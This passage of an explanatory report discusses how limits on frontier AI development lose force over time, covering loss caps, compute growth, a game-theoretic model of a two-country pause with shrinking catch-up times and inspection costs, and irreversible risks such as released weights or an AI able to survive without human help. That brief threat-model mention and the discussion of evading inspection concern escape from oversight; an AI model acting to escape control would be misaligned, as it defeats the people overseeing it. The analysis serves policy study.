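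This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a developer trains with more compute, and it does not reflect post-training at all. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress in that time came from post-training and reasoning. There is also little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

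Even so, a regulator who had used the trend up to 2025 to plan how fast to tighten a limit on pretraining would probably have tightened it much too slowly in 2026.

### Ideas that pile up

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once, with plenty of spare compute. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw does not claim this is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

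If gw is right, OpenAI accidentally ran an experiment on what happens when large training runs stall but research goes on. A slowdown that delayed only training would deliberately create the software overhang that Lifland warns about. Suppose that a rule stops all large runs for a year. Researchers keep testing ideas in small experiments and make training three times as efficient. Meanwhile companies keep buying chips. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a company's own compute grows at that rate, its first run after the delay has the effect of

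3 × 2.5 = 7.5

times as much compute as its last run before it. The company makes a year's progress in one step, and the rule has delayed the models trained during that year much more than the ones that come after it.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains that other limits leave companies with different ways to speed up once the rules end. A company that had to move compute from research to serving customers can move it back. A company under a waiting period accumulates models that are better than the ones its researchers may use. Almost any slowdown therefore carries some risk of a burst of AI progress afterwards, unless governments lift the limit gradually.

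Pachocki proposes limiting the loss itself. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Such a limit would not loosen as algorithms improved, because a better algorithm would only let a developer reach the same loss with less compute. But unused ideas would still accumulate while the limit was in place.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. In Lorica's summary, two of these are that developers would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would spend the extra time finding better ways to train.

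Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could cheat, for example with a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinitely bad score but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be harder to spot. They also think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the proposal, and would support it much more if it also restricted the buildup of unused ideas.

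### Why an honest pause gets harder to protect

The danger described so far comes from research that the rules allow. But *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows that an agreement between two countries to stop all capabilities research could weaken with time even if both kept their word, because they would keep adding chips.

In Gan's model, two countries pause when one is six months behind the other. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed. The follower can progress by doing its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. The follower therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

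In a simplified version with constant compute, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u) / δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. If δ is 13.2% and u is 3.9, T is 12 months.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so the same research effort becomes twice as productive each year. After two years of an honest pause, the follower is as far behind as before, but it could do its own research four times as fast. Dividing u by four in the formula reduces T to about 5.2 months. The full model, which also includes growth during the secret program, gives 5.74 months.

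Inspectors therefore have less and less time to discover a secret program. If they need ten months, they would discover it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year into it, when the catch-up time is 8.61 months.

### What happens at month 18.9

Gan next asks how long both countries would choose to stay in the agreement. In arbitrary units, each country gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret breakout that succeeds. Compared with keeping to the pause, a country that cheats gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught. To deter cheating, the chance of catching it in time has to be at least 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

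A 32% chance of catching a cheat costs more to achieve when there is less time. If inspectors make an average of m discoveries a month when there is something to find, their chance of catching a cheat within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383 / w. Inspections cost each country 27 units for each unit of m, so reaching 32% costs each about 10.3 / w units. Each country will spend at most 1.5 units, its gain from a pause compared with a race.

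| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. After that, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the countries, so they would no longer agree to it voluntarily. Nothing visible changes on that date, as the follower has not caught up and inspectors could still deter cheating if someone paid them to.

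Different terms move the date:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never works |

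The pause in the example lasts 36 months. After month 31.8, a secret program would no longer have time to catch up before the planned restart, so halving the cost of monitoring is enough to protect nearly the whole pause. Plan A's pause would be longer, at five years.

Safety research and cheaper monitoring only help the countries tolerate a shrinking catch-up time. To stop it from shrinking, they would have to stop adding compute, for instance by limiting chip production, as the MIRI draft allows. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would then stay constant at somewhat more than 12 months, because a secret program could not add chips either.

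The limits also hold longer when compute grows more slowly. Gan considers another case, with two equal countries, where a secret program needs a 12-month lead to be decisive. If compute doubles every six months, their agreement works until month 12.4. Putting Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time into Gan's formula moves this to about month 17.

The idea that catch-up time shrinks is much more convincing than the specific dates. The dates depend heavily on the values the countries place on each outcome, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. In the main scenario, an open race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader's government believed that figure, it would rather stay paused than resume the race, even after catching the follower cheating, so its threat to resume would not be credible. Safety research makes a race less deadly over time, and the agreement would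 work only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

Another assumption in the model is that the follower wins as soon as it overtakes the leader's frozen level. Even if the follower broke out at the start and the leader did nothing for 36 months, the leader would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. A breakout is therefore a serious threat only if the follower could use its temporary lead, perhaps militarily, before the leader overtook it again.

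### What nobody can take back

Governments can revise a treaty, but some developments would leave them with nothing to enforce. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI:

- Four are reversible, such as countries refusing inspections or AI companies lobbying successfully against restraint.
- Six are difficult to reverse, such as chips spreading too widely to track, or society coming to depend on AI.
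- Five are almost impossible to reverse. Two of these are continued algorithmic progress and new kinds of AI that need much less compute. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of an AI that can survive without human help.

Barnett counts a model that could automate much of AI research as dangerous. Training such a model might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The developer also could not prove that it had deleted every copy, since training a large model normally involves copying the weights to many chips and saving many versions. Once such a model had been trained, governments would have to monitor inference as well as training.

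Publishing the weights makes this much worse. The best open models take up about 1 terabyte, which just fits into the memory of a server with eight H200 chips. The MIRI draft would not require anyone to register that server. A treaty could forbid people to run the model, but inspectors would have little chance of finding everyone who did.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, 2026) suggests that the limits might not hold for long. If a closed model gained a dangerous ability in cybersecurity and nobody restricted open models, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar ability about half a year later. A slowdown that covered only the leading closed developers would not prevent this, because open developers, like Gan's follower, would be free to catch up once the leaders had stopped advancing.

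Barnett warns that there may be no clear sign when governments pass a point of no return, and therefore recommends acting early. For example, governments could encourage small customers to rent computing over the internet instead of buying chips, so that the chips stay in large data centers. They could also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries that would probably refuse inspections. These steps are well justified because they would give up fairly little and governments could reverse them. Banning every model that might become dangerous is harder to justify, since it would sacrifice real benefits on the basis of tests that Barnett admits are poor.

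### Which limits age fastest

| Limit | What weakens it | How governments could adjust it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Better algorithms | Lower the cap and monitor smaller clusters |
| Slow links built into chips | Training methods that need less communication | Replace the chips |
| Cap on the research share | Growth in total compute | Lower the percentage |
| Waiting period | Better software for using older models | Lengthen the wait |
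| List of approved models | Better software, and more computing per answer | Remove models from the list |
| Removal of an ability | Retraining | Impossible once the weights are public |

A fixed training cap would probably lose its effect fastest, followed by slow links, which are also the hardest to update. A limit on the share of computing power used for research would weaken as companies bought more chips. If a company cut its research share from 66% to 15% and its total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would be using as much for research as before the cut after about 19 months.

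A waiting period holds up best over time because it has the most effect when progress is fastest. But it can backfire if only the leading country adopts it. In Gan's simulations, a rule that made the leader do research with older models raised the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 87% while the follower kept racing. The rule slowed the leader mostly toward the end, when models were most dangerous, which gave the follower time to catch up.

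To stop one country from blocking an update, negotiators could write the schedule into the agreement. For example, the cap could fall to a third of its previous level every year unless both sides vote to keep it where it is. But estimates of progress range from threefold to sixtyfold, so any fixed schedule could easily be wrong.

### A year or two of delay

A temporary limit could still be useful. Larsen and colleagues argue that a delay followed by a burst of progress is harmful overall only if the burst does more harm than the extra time does good. Governments might also extend the limit, or lift it slowly enough to avoid a burst.

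A short limit is also easier to maintain. Barnett thinks governments would need to restrict research only if they wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts more than a year and a half without any change to its terms. That is longer than the year Larsen and Dean hope to gain from a research cap.

The benefit depends on what people do with the time. In Gan's model, both countries continue safety research during the pause, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 27% after 12 months and to 7% after 24. These figures assume that the first country to finish building its AI also ends the danger from the other country's. If both countries finish theirs, a 24-month pause reduces the probability only from 99% to 79%. In that case, a year or two would be worth most if the countries also used it to agree on what happens when the pause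 ends.
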